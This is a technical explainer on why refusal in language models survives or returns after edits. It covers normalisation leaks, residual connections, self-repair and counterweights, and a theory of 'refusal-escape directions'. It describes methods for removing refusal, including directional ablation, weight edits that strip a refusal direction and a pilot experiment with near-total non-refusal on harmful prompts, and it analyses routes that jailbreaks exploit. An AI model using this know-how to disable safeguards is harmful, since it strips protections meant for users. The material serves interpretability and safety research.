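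Normalisation can give a vector a component along a direction it was at right angles to, as a two-coordinate example shows. The vector (1, 1) is at right angles to (1, −1), since their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. The root mean square of (1, 1) is already 1, so rescaling doesn't change it. Multiplying by gains of (1, 3) then gives (1, 3), whose dot product with (1, −1) is −2, so the vector now has a component along (1, −1).

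Trained models have unequal gains. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each vector before and after normalisation. In Llama 3 8B, the angle averaged about 20 degrees at the normalisation before attention and 25 degrees at the one before the MLP. Llama uses RMSNorm, so the gains must cause all of this rotation. The angles don't show which way the vectors turn, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions most of the change could easily be orthogonal to the refusal direction.

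In a plain pre-norm model such as Llama, the turning doesn't put anything back into the residual stream, because the gains act only on the copy that enters the sublayer. Merging the gains into the sublayer's first weight matrix gives exactly the same model with gain-free normalisation, so the component along r in the turned copy is an artefact of the coordinates used to describe it. If refusal returns in such a model, a sublayer must have written something to the residual stream that brings it back.

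### Normalisation between a sublayer and the addition

The situation changes when a model normalises a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The first Gemma models normalise only before each sublayer, whereas Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalise both before and after, according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). If y is the sublayer's output, these later models add

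g ⊙ y/RMS(y)

to the stream. Suppose a researcher has edited the sublayer's weights so that y never has a component along r. The amount that still reaches the stream along r is

(g₁y₁r₁ + g₂y₂r₂ + … + gₙyₙrₙ)/RMS(y)

When all the gains are equal, the component along r is the shared gain times y·r, which is zero. When they are unequal, the component is generally not zero. With r = (0.707, −0.707), gains of (1, 3) and y = (1, 1), the sublayer adds (1, 3) to the stream, which has a component of −1.41 along r. With y = (−1, −1), the component is +1.41. A sublayer edited never to write along r can therefore still do so, with either sign.

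This derivation from the formulas shows only that a leak is possible. Some possible outputs would produce one unless the gains were equal on every coordinate that r uses. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 computes each gain as 1 plus a learned number, so the gains would be equal only if training had left those numbers equal. A leak would restore refusal only if the surviving part of y, which determines what leaks, differed between harmful and harmless requests in the right way.

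The derivation also limits a result from Arditi and colleagues, who proved that removing r from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the residual stream. Their proof assumes that the edited matrix writes directly to the stream, which is not true when a normalisation follows the sublayer. Ablating r from the stream itself still works in such a model, because the projection comes after the sublayer's output is added and removes all of the component along r, including any that the normalisation reintroduced.

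The extra normalisation also rescales the sublayer's output y, by an amount that depends on the cosine between y and the refusal direction r. This cosine could be much larger than the one between r and the whole stream, since a sublayer's output may lie mainly along r on some prompts. At a cosine of 0.9, deleting r would enlarge the rest of that sublayer's contribution by a factor of 2.3.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) appears to contain the only measurement of the leak. It compares how well refusal survives attempts to edit it out of the weights of older and newer models. In tests on 972 harmful prompts, edits that took the gains into account left between 3.1 and 19.9 percentage points less refusal than edits that ignored them, across four Gemma and OLMo models that normalise after the sublayer.

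All four results have the same sign, which supports the derivation, but their size is uncertain. Young made one run per model, and when he repeated other edits on two smaller models, refusal rates typically varied by about 9 points. The largest reduction, 19.9 points, came from a Gemma 4 model that also lost 21.4 points on tests of general ability, so damage to the model may account for some of it. Young did not test Gemma 3.

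In these experiments the leak favoured safety because it helped refusal survive. The same effect could undermine a developer's attempt to delete a direction that promotes harmful replies by editing the weights, but there seems to be no published test of that case. Ordinary safety fine-tuning is less exposed because it adjusts the weights with every normalisation running, so the training signal already reflects what the gains do to each sublayer's output. The leak is mainly a problem for edits calculated without accounting for the second normalisation.

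A fair test of how much that normalisation leaks would run the model as usual and record the component along r just after the second normalisation. Switching the normalisation off would be less clean because it also alters the residual stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that replacing it with an identity map in trained Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters drastically changed the structure of the stream at every size.

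### Mean subtraction in LayerNorm

LayerNorm can make a zeroed component nonzero again even when all its gains are equal, because it subtracts the vector's mean from every coordinate. Ablating the first coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1) leaves (0, 1, 1, 1), which has a mean of 0.75. Subtracting the mean gives (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Without the ablation, LayerNorm would have produced (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the sublayer receives the deleted coordinate at the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

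In general, if x has no component along r, subtracting the mean μ leaves a component of

−μ(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

before rescaling. This is zero if either the coordinates of x or those of r average to zero. Geometrically, subtracting the mean deletes the component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), so it can restore r only if both x and r have a component along that vector.

In real models, LayerNorm usually restores very little of the edited direction r. Gupta and colleagues found that in four of the five LayerNorm models they measured, the stream x was on average within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle to the uniform vector. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the angle was 101 degrees, a cosine of −0.2. Even if r overlapped with the uniform vector just as much, the restored component would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the length of x. An arbitrary direction in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions typically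 has a cosine of about 0.025 with the uniform vector, which would reduce the restored component to 0.5%.

Rewriting LayerNorm in an equivalent form can remove the effect altogether. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes LayerNorm as a fixed mean-removing matrix followed by RMSNorm and then LayerNorm's gains and offset. The matrix can be merged into the weights that come before it. In a model converted this way, the components of every residual-stream vector average to zero. The same is true of any refusal direction computed as a difference of such vectors, so mean subtraction has nothing to restore.

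The effect is also absent from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in most recent refusal experiments, because they use RMSNorm. It still matters for work on GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm. LayerNorm's learned offset b can also point along r, but it adds the same amount on every prompt, so it can't by itself make a model refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

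## How residual connections carry behaviour past an edit

Normalisation changes how sublayers read the residual stream after an edit, but the residual connections determine what is still there to read. Written out term by term, the final sum for a token is:

x_final = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are what the attention and MLP sublayers add in each of the L layers. Taking the dot product of each term with r splits the refusal component into one number per term. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use this sum in *The Hydra Effect* to calculate each layer's contribution to a token's score, holding the final normalisation factor fixed so that the contributions add up.

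In a transformer, residual connections carry earlier contributions around an edited sublayer, and later sublayers can add more. Without these connections, each layer's output would replace its input, so all information would have to pass through the edited layer.

### What each kind of edit leaves behind

Suppose three components (sublayers, or parts of them) add 2, 3 and 1 along r, in that order. The table shows what remains after different edits if the unedited components keep adding the same amounts.

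| What the researcher edits | Left along r | What can still add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | All three components |
| The second component's output | 3 | The components before and after it |
| The stream, once, just after the second component | 1 | The third component |
| The stream, after every addition | 0 | Nothing |
| Every matrix that writes to the stream | 0 | Any matrix missing from the list |

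In practice the third component may not keep adding 1, because its input is the edited stream. If it was copying part of its input along r, a projection just before it leaves nothing to copy. If it was responding to a harmful subject represented along another direction, the projection doesn't affect that information, and the component still adds 1.

An edit at one token can also miss information held at other tokens, and attention in a later layer can bring the removed component back from them. Joad and colleagues looked for refusal features at a single position, just before the model begins its response. They cite evidence that related directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message.

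Projecting out r only at the end of every layer can still leave a gap. Suppose attention adds 2 along r, and the MLP in the same layer reads that 2 and adds 2 along a different direction. The projection then removes the component along r but leaves the same information in the other direction. Arditi and colleagues closed this gap by also projecting r out of the residual stream between attention and the MLP.

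Editing the writing matrices removes r at its source if the list of matrices is complete and no normalisation follows the edited matrix. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that the usual list is incomplete for a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token.

These edits leave the other directions unchanged, and the residual connections carry those directions forward in full. Chen, Liu and Cao therefore include both residual addition and normalisation among the sources of input changes that turn a refusal into an answer.

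### Refusal at different depths

The effect of a single-layer edit depends on its depth. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components that match different categories of request, then removes them at different layers. Removing the component for harmful requests at layer 9 had almost no effect on those requests. An effect appeared at layer 20 and persisted through layer 31. Removing another component had an effect at layer 9 that stayed roughly constant at later layers.

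The edit at layer 9 may have done so little because later layers added the component again, or because the model had not yet written much of it by layer 9. Only the first would be a bypass. Recording the component just before the edit and again several layers later would distinguish the two explanations.

At layer 31, removing the same component also changed how the model declined. Replies that had begun "I cannot provide instructions" became warnings that the request was dangerous or that a substance was highly toxic. Evidently, earlier layers had written information about the danger, and the late edit did not remove it.

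An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 asked whether refusal depends on any one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32. The experimenter computed a separate difference of means at each layer, using 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and the same number of harmless ones. When the experimenter tested the layers singly, layer 12 had the strongest effect. Three broader edits then went through a test on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench:

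| Directions removed | Replies without a refusal keyword | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with no edit at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score measures the model's tendency to open with a refusal. The few apparent refusals in the first two rows were false positives. For example, one compliant reply contained "illegally", which matched the keyword "illegal".

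Leaving out layer 12, the most effective layer, made no difference, which shows that editing it is unnecessary when the researcher edits all the others. The residual connection carries whatever lies along the refusal direction at layer 12 to layer 13, where the next projection removes most of it if the two layers' directions are similar. The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers, but to show that, one would have to disable refusal at layer 12 alone and find that other layers still produced it.

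All three edits also left almost no refusals, so the success rates could not reveal any difference between them. The refusal scores do differ, and suggest that removing layer 12's direction works better than removing most layers' own directions. But the score is an imperfect guide to behaviour. When the experimenter steered the model towards refusal on 100 harmless prompts, a request for the first line of a story scored 8.04, well towards refusal, yet the model still complied. The experiment used one model and 100 prompts per condition, so it is best treated as a pilot.

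### A fixed counterweight can look like repair

We can extend the earlier example with a fourth component that reads the total along r and writes back minus half of it. With no edit, it reads 6 and writes −3, so the final total is 3.

Suppose a researcher deletes the component that adds 3. The fourth component now reads 3 and writes −1.5, so the final total is 1.5. The total fell by only half of the 3 that the deleted component had contributed, although nothing in the network adapted. The fourth component multiplies its input by −½ both before and after the deletion, so it subtracts less when its input is smaller. This makes half of the loss seem to have been repaired.

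A component like this weakens the behaviour even in the unedited model. Deleting the fourth component instead would raise the total from 3 to 6 and strengthen refusal.

A true backup would contribute nothing while the main component worked and take over when it failed. McGrath and colleagues contrast this kind of self-repair with erasure in a toy model, y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and becomes u otherwise. If u = 4, y is 0 under erasure and 4 under self-repair, and deleting x changes neither value. The fourth component above is a half-strength version of erasure.

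### The Hydra effect

Both patterns seemed to occur in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with that sublayer's output on other prompts. They recorded how much this changed each later sublayer's contribution to the token that had scored highest before the replacement.

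"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when the output of attention in layer 18 was replaced, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the top token's score. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lowered the top token's score in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention output that supported the token was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

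The MLPs compensated as one would expect of a counterweight. Compensation was most regular when the team removed attention at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later changes, and almost all of it came from MLPs. The growth in attention looks more like a true backup, but the team did not establish its cause. Earlier researchers had suggested dropout, a training method that encourages spare capacity by randomly switching off parts of a network, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

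Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads rather than whole sublayers. They found that compensation was usually partial, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the missing head. They traced it to normalisation and to small sets of MLP neurons that differed between prompts, and thought a single explanation was unlikely.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the fixed counterweight is the only explanation. Deleting a component can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because it tests only one level of damage. Partial damage can distinguish them, because a counterweight should respond in proportion to the damage, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the damage reaches some threshold.

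The team used chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and the main tests used between 478 and 598 pairs per model. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by how far the model's scores favoured the correct answer. The team called these neurons the core and changed their activations by a controlled dose:

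λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the researcher sets a core neuron to. m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal activations on the prompt and on its partner, and Δ is the neuron's activation on the partner minus its activation on the prompt.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 is a dose of 1, setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, which fully swaps the signal. Setting it to zero, the most common form of deletion, is a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full swap. For the false statement, Δ is +4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +1.5 and strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Rushing and Nanda instead replaced an activation with its value on an unrelated prompt, which gives a dose that varies with the prompt drawn. This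 could explain some of the erratic compensation they saw.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict follows an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ

They measure E by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt and recording how much support for the correct verdict is lost. The constant "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

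The earlier example fits this law. If the component that normally adds 3 adds 3λ instead, while the others still add 2 and 1, the fourth component writes −½(3 + 3λ), or −1.5 − 1.5λ, so "own" and γ are both −1.5. At λ = 1 it writes −3 and at λ = 0 it writes −1.5, as before.

The team tested 81 units downstream of the core, mostly MLP neurons, and reports that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The other 13 had slopes too close to zero or too uncertain to count. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because the team selected units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie".

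The figure of 68 is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems, because a unit counted if its slope differed reliably from zero, however well the line fitted. The better test used doses of ½ and −½, which the team left out when fitting. At those doses, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a quadratic curve had about a sixth of their error. Ahmad and colleagues accept that this establishes that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. A smooth response is still evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

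They also tested the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had identified for a different task, choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Of the ten heads that the edit could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of those seven as backups. This is the best evidence that apparent backups can be counterweights, although it comes from one small model. The final normalisation, which matters more when researchers delete a component than when they swap its signal, accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three units checked.

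The account probably doesn't explain all self-repair. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral chat models, the main counterweights restored only about 6% to 11% of the support the edit destroyed. The 70% in *The Hydra Effect* comes from a different model, task and measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest other mechanisms could also contribute. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results don't rule out units that are inactive in the normal model and become active only after an ablation.

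### Whether the dose account covers refusal

Nobody appears to have tested the account on refusal, and Ahmad and colleagues leave partial recovery after refusal edits to future work. The account may not carry over unchanged. Their models gave a verdict in a single token, whereas a refusal spans a whole reply. Their core was one or two neurons, but many sublayers can write along a refusal direction. They also found the same counterweights in the base versions of all four models. Chat models acquire most of their refusal behaviour after pretraining, so pretraining may not have produced units that oppose it.

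Such counterweights, if they exist, would affect steering and ablation quite differently. If a developer steers by adding 4 along r and a later component subtracts half of that, the push shrinks to 2 on every prompt, so the developer can measure the loss and add more, up to the limit that normalisation sets. A backup mechanism that cancelled the push only on certain prompts would be much harder to correct for.

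Dang and Ngo's average cosines for the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, allow a rough estimate of the dose from directional ablation. If the vectors are about equally long, the midpoint is 0.02 and Δ for a harmful prompt is −0.60, so setting the component to zero is a dose of about −0.07. Ablation at that layer would remove the signal almost exactly, without reversing it. Any counterweights would stop opposing refusal, and some of the lost refusal could seem to return.

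Refusal could not return selectively through a component that reads only the ablated direction r. Ahmad and colleagues show that when an edit sets the core to the same value on every prompt, later units can no longer use it to tell the two classes apart. After ablation at every layer, a component that reads only r receives zero from harmful and harmless prompts alike. It could make the model more inclined to refuse everything, but not to refuse a burglary plan while still explaining the benefits of yoga. To refuse selectively, the model would need information about harm that reaches later layers along other directions.

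## A formula for the routes that remain: refusal-escape directions

Ablation and steering change a model's internals, but some attackers can only change the prompt. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for that case. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and look for small changes to it that move the model towards answering without altering how it represents the harmful meaning. They call these changes refusal-escape directions. Each term in the formula comes from one kind of operation, such as normalisation or the residual addition.

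The theory covers any model that refuses some requests. It doesn't assume that safety training changed only a few directions, so a route it identifies might exist however broad the training was.

### Harmful meaning and the refuse-or-answer direction

In this theory, an input is the whole table of starting vectors, one per token. If a model has 4,096 coordinates per token, a 20-token prompt is a table of 81,920 numbers. A direction is a pattern of small changes to all of these numbers.

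The harmful-meaning subspace, U, contains the input directions that affect the model's reading of the harm in a request. A change at right angles to U leaves that reading the same to first order, though it may have higher-order effects. U can differ between prompts. Chen and colleagues assume that such a subspace exists rather than deriving it from the network. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides independent evidence that refusal can fail while harm remains detectable inside the model. It found that when roleplay prevented refusal, the internal contrast between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request itself but weakened where the reply begins.

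The refuse-or-answer direction, Y, is at the other end of the network, after the final normalisation. It points from refusing towards answering, so the dot product of the model's final vector with Y gives an answering score. Y can also be a subspace of several directions, and the formula then applies to each separately.

Suppose an input has just two coordinates, h for harm and s for style, and the answering score is −3h + 2s. The slope of the score is (−3, 2). U is the h axis, and removing the part of the slope along U leaves (0, 2), which is the refusal-escape direction. Raising s by 0.1 raises the answering score by 0.2 and leaves h where it was. The general definition is the same:

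R = (slope of the answering score with respect to the input) − (the part of that slope inside U)

Chen and colleagues prove that R captures every first-order route of this kind, so a change at right angles to both U and R has no first-order effect on the score. For a single Y, each prompt has one R, however large the network is. If refusal depended only on harmful meaning, R would be zero, which Chen and colleagues treat as the ideal.

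A jailbreak may add hundreds of words to a prompt, so it is rarely a small change. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it as a continuous path from the original prompt to the jailbreak, with every small step at right angles to U. The effects of the steps add up (as an integral), and the jailbreak succeeds if the total moves the score from refusing to answering. Intermediate points on the path are blends of token vectors that match no actual text, so someone typing prompts can enter the jailbreak at the end of the path but not the points before it.

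### Pushing U forward and pulling Y back

U describes changes at the input and Y describes changes at the output, so comparing them inside the network requires moving both. The tool for this is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. If J_t is the Jacobian of step t, it turns a small change in that step's input into the resulting change in its output. Pushing U forward means applying the Jacobians in order:

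U_{t+1} = J_t U_t

Y goes the other way, through the transposed matrices (rows and columns swapped):

G_T = Y, and G_t = J_tᵀ G_{t+1}

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same calculation. G_t measures how sensitive the final score is to each coordinate at step t. It splits into a part A_t inside U_t and a part R_t at right angles to U_t. At the input, R_0 is the refusal-escape direction R.

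Now take one step backwards. Since G_{t+1} = A_{t+1} + R_{t+1},

G_t = J_tᵀ A_{t+1} + J_tᵀ R_{t+1}

The last term has no component in U_t. For any direction u in U_t, the dot product of J_tᵀ R_{t+1} with u equals the dot product of R_{t+1} with J_t u. This is zero because J_t u lies in U_{t+1} and R_{t+1} is perpendicular to U_{t+1}.

J_tᵀ A_{t+1} has no such guarantee. Its part outside U_t is the leakage source, B_t, which gives

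R_t = B_t + J_tᵀ R_{t+1}

Applying this at every step from the end of the network to the start gives the full formula:

R_0 = B_0 + J_0ᵀ B_1 + J_0ᵀ J_1ᵀ B_2 + … + (J_0ᵀ J_1ᵀ … J_{T−1}ᵀ) R_T

R_T, the part of Y that lies outside U_T, is the terminal source.

A leakage source arises when the final decision relies on a harm signal that something other than harm can alter on the way. The terminal source arises when the decision relies partly on something that isn't a harm signal, such as the tone of a request.

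The formula is an exact identity between slopes that lets us divide R among the network's operations. We can calculate R itself without the formula, using only one backward pass through the network and one projection.

### Five kinds of source

In a pre-norm model, each layer contains two residual blocks of the form x + F(x), where F is normalisation followed by attention or an MLP. The Jacobian of such a block is I + J_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of F. Pulling a direction G back through the block gives G + J_Fᵀ G. The first term comes through the residual connection and the second through F.

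Chen and colleagues use this to divide each block's leakage into four terms. In the table, A is the part of the pulled-back direction that lies inside the harmful-meaning subspace at the block's output. A sublayer's "harm outputs" are the changes in its output caused by changes inside U at the block's input.

| Term | How it arises | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A travels back along the residual connection and no longer fits inside U | Residual |
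| Addition | Part of A lies outside the sublayer's harm outputs and travels back through the sublayer | Residual |
| Sublayer | The rest of A travels back through the sublayer and partly leaves the subspace at the sublayer's input | Attention or MLP |
| Normalisation | What stayed inside that subspace travels back through normalisation and partly leaves U | Normalisation |

A model with 32 layers has 256 of these terms, plus one for the final normalisation and one terminal source. Adding them up by type gives

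R = S_norm + S_res + S_attn + S_MLP + S_terminal

where each S is a sum of contributions already carried back to the input. Gemma 3's extra normalisations add two more terms per layer.

### Normalisation can dilute the harm signal

In a two-coordinate example where the first coordinate represents harm, RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 leaves (1, 1) unchanged, because its root mean square is 1. Raising the second coordinate to 2 increases the root mean square to about 1.58, so the output is about (0.63, 1.26). The harm coordinate is still 1 before normalisation, but the next sublayer receives 0.63. If refusal required a normalised harm value of at least 0.8, this change would prevent it. The same rescaling has the opposite effect after an ablation, when it enlarges whatever remains.

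At the starting point, the normalised harm value falls with a slope of −0.5, and the formula gives the same number. The Jacobian of RMSNorm at (1, 1) has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). It maps U, the first axis, to the line spanned by (1, −1). More harm raises the first output and lowers the second because normalisation fixes the length of the whole vector.

Suppose refusal depends on the first output, so the readout is (1, 0). This readout and those in the later examples measure refusing rather than answering, so an attacker would move against R. The readout (1, 0) splits into A = (0.5, −0.5) along that line and a terminal source of (0.5, 0.5) at right angles to it. Pulling A back gives (0.5, −0.5) again, and the part of that result outside U is (0, −0.5), the slope found above.

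Pulling the terminal source back gives (0, 0), because (0.5, 0.5) points along the vector itself and changing the vector's length doesn't change RMSNorm's output. The nonzero terminal source therefore contributes nothing, and the whole refusal-escape direction comes from normalisation.

The effect is large here because there are only two coordinates. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1, raising one coordinate other than the harm coordinate to 2 lowers the normalised harm value by about 0.04%. Halving it would take a much larger change, such as raising all the other coordinates to about 2 or a single one to about 111.

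The result also depends on the definition of harmful meaning. The example measured harm before normalisation. If a researcher instead defined harmful meaning as the harm value that the sublayer receives after normalisation, U at the input would be the line through (1, −1). The pulled-back readout (0.5, −0.5) would then lie entirely inside U, and R would be zero, even though the network and its behaviour had not changed. Before applying the formula, a researcher therefore has to decide whether dilution bypasses the model's reading of harm or changes that reading.

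### Residual connections can mix harm with other information

The residual example omits normalisation, and its sublayer copies the first coordinate onto the second axis, F(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₁). The residual connection adds the original vector, so the block outputs (x₁, x₂ + x₁). U is again the first axis. A change in x₁ moves both output coordinates by the same amount, so the block maps U to the line through the origin and (1, 1).

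With a readout of (1, 0), the refusal score is x₁. It depends only on harm, so there should be no refusal-escape direction. The readout splits into A = (0.5, 0.5) and a terminal source of (0.5, −0.5). Pulling A back gives (1, 0.5), and removing the part along U leaves a leakage of (0, 0.5). Pulling the terminal source back gives (0, −0.5), which cancels the leakage exactly.

With a readout of (1, 1), the score is 2x₁ + x₂. The readout now lies entirely along the pushed-forward U, so the terminal source is zero. Pulling the readout back gives (2, 1), and the leakage is (0, 1).

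| Readout | Refusal score | Leakage | Terminal contribution | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁ | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the second case, an attacker can lower x₂ by 1 and cut the refusal score by 1 without changing x₁. This route exists because the sublayer wrote harm information onto an axis where the residual connection already carried other information, so a readout of that axis gets only the sum of the two.

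In the first case the leakage source is nonzero but harmless. Even a large source is not by itself a vulnerability, because only the sum of all the contributions affects behaviour.

A large residual source shows where a mismatch appears in the accounting, but it does not establish that the residual connection caused the mismatch. Suppose the sublayer instead copies the second coordinate onto the first axis, F(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, 0), and the readout is (1, 0). The score is now x₁ + x₂ and R is (0, 1). The sublayer seems to be the cause, since it copied unrelated information onto the harm axis. But it doesn't respond to x₁, so it has no harm outputs, and the formula assigns the entire leakage to the addition term, which counts as residual. Deleting the residual connection wouldn't help, because the score would become x₂ alone.

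### When the sources vanish

Attention and MLP sublayers have many weights that training can adjust to change their own leakage. Chen and colleagues argue that the other three kinds of source have no comparable freedom, because whether they vanish depends on how the directions around them line up. For each, they derive an exact condition, which must hold for every input in the region under study:

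| Source | Condition for it to be zero |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | After A travels back through normalisation, it still lies inside U |
| Residual | A lies inside U at the block's input and also among the sublayer's harm outputs |
| Terminal | Y lies inside the pushed-forward subspace U_T |

Under the terminal condition, any change at the last step that moves the model between refusing and answering must be one that a change in harmful meaning could have produced. Y is fixed while U_T varies with the input, so U_T would have to contain the same direction for every input in the region.

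The residual condition is stricter than safety requires. If U has one dimension and A isn't zero, the condition requires the sublayer to write its harm information along exactly the direction it came from. The sublayer that copies x₁ onto the second axis fails this test with both readouts, including the one for which R is zero. A sublayer with a constant output can't contribute anything to R, but it also fails, because it has no harm outputs for A to lie among. Chen and colleagues state the condition for the mismatch at the addition, before it passes back through the sublayer, so failing the condition doesn't guarantee any effect at the input.

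They also prove that if one of these conditions fails anywhere in a connected region, the corresponding source is nonzero on a dense open subset of that region. Every input in the region therefore has inputs arbitrarily close to it where the source is nonzero, and the source stays nonzero for some distance around each of those. The inputs where the source is zero have no volume, by a theorem that Mityagin (2015) proves briefly in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*.

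A nonzero slope can still be small. In the normalisation example, with the harm coordinate fixed at 1, the slope is zero only when the other coordinate is exactly 0. At 0.01, it is only about −0.014.

### Why exact removal can conflict with usefulness

If the conditions fail, the attention and MLP sublayers must compensate. According to Chen and colleagues, these sublayers could rearrange the surrounding directions until the conditions hold, produce leakage of their own that cancels the rest, or change their Jacobians so that later sources no longer reach the input. The same sublayers also have to produce useful replies to benign requests.

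The safety–utility theorem concerns E(X), the combined action of the attention and MLP sublayers at input X. Removing every refusal-escape direction in a harmful region requires E to equal some function E_h there, and preserving the intended behaviour in a benign region requires E to equal some function E_b there. If E_h and E_b are different functions, no single setting of the weights can meet both requirements exactly.

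The proof depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that all the functions involved are real-analytic, meaning that near every point each one equals its own Taylor series. Without this assumption, a function could be zero in one region and nonzero in another. Suppose a real-analytic function is zero throughout an open region. All its derivatives are zero there too, so its Taylor series is zero, and the function is also zero slightly beyond the region's edge. Repeating the argument extends the zero to everything connected to the starting region. This is the identity theorem, which *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) states in the form needed here: two analytic functions that agree on an open part of a connected domain agree on all of it.

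If E equals E_h throughout the harmful region, it equals E_h everywhere connected to that region, including the benign region. E must also equal E_b there, so E_h and E_b agree on the benign region and therefore everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

In the residual example, the readout (1, 1) gave a refusal score of 2x₁ + x₂, and the dependence on x₂ was the problem. The sublayer can remove it by also writing −x₂ on the second axis, which makes the block's output (x₁, x₁) and the score 2x₁. But x₂ might hold something the model needs for benign requests, such as the language of the reply. The sublayer could instead write −g·x₂, where g may depend on the input. Then g would have to be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones, but an analytic g can't be exactly 1 throughout one region and exactly 0 throughout another that is connected to it.

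### How much the theorem rules out

The word "exactly" matters a great deal here. In the same example, suppose that x₁ is above 3 for harmful requests and below 1 for benign ones, and let

g = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x₁ − 2)))

This function is analytic, so the theorem applies to it. g is within about two billionths of 1 for harmful requests and of 0 for benign ones. The refusal-escape direction on harmful requests is (0, 1 − g), which is far too small to matter. For requests with x₁ near 2, g would take intermediate values. The theorem does not rule out such a gate, though nothing guarantees that training would find one. Chen and colleagues say that practical defences may need only to push refusal-escape directions below a useful threshold, and that the drawbacks of doing so have not yet been measured.

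The assumption that E_h and E_b differ is just as important. Chen and colleagues think identical requirements are very unlikely, but they don't prove that the requirements differ in every model. The residual example suggests that a model with spare dimensions might avoid the conflict. If we add an empty third coordinate, the sublayer can subtract x₂ from the second axis and write it onto the third, which gives the output (x₁, x₁, x₂). A refusal readout of (1, 1, 0) then gives 2x₁, so R is zero, and x₂ remains available for benign requests. The sublayer can do this on every input without a gate. Later layers would have to read x₂ from its new place, which may be hard to arrange in a trained model, but a residual stream with thousands of coordinates has room for such moves.

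This example also shows a weakness in the theorem's setup, which treats each requirement as one particular function that the sublayers must match. A model could give the same useful replies through many different internal calculations, and could perhaps remove its refusal-escape directions in many ways too. To establish a conflict in a real model, one would have to show that no acceptable way of being useful is compatible with any way of removing R.

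The analytic assumption is reasonable for many networks, but not all. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer's final vector is analytic in its weights and input embeddings if its activation function is analytic, as GPT-2's GELU is, and its normalisation adds a small positive constant before dividing, as standard versions do. They name quantisation, which rounds numbers to save memory, and non-smooth activation functions as exceptions. Their theorem covers the network itself, but Chen and colleagues also need the projections onto the pushed-forward subspaces to be analytic, which can fail where a Jacobian reduces a subspace's dimension.

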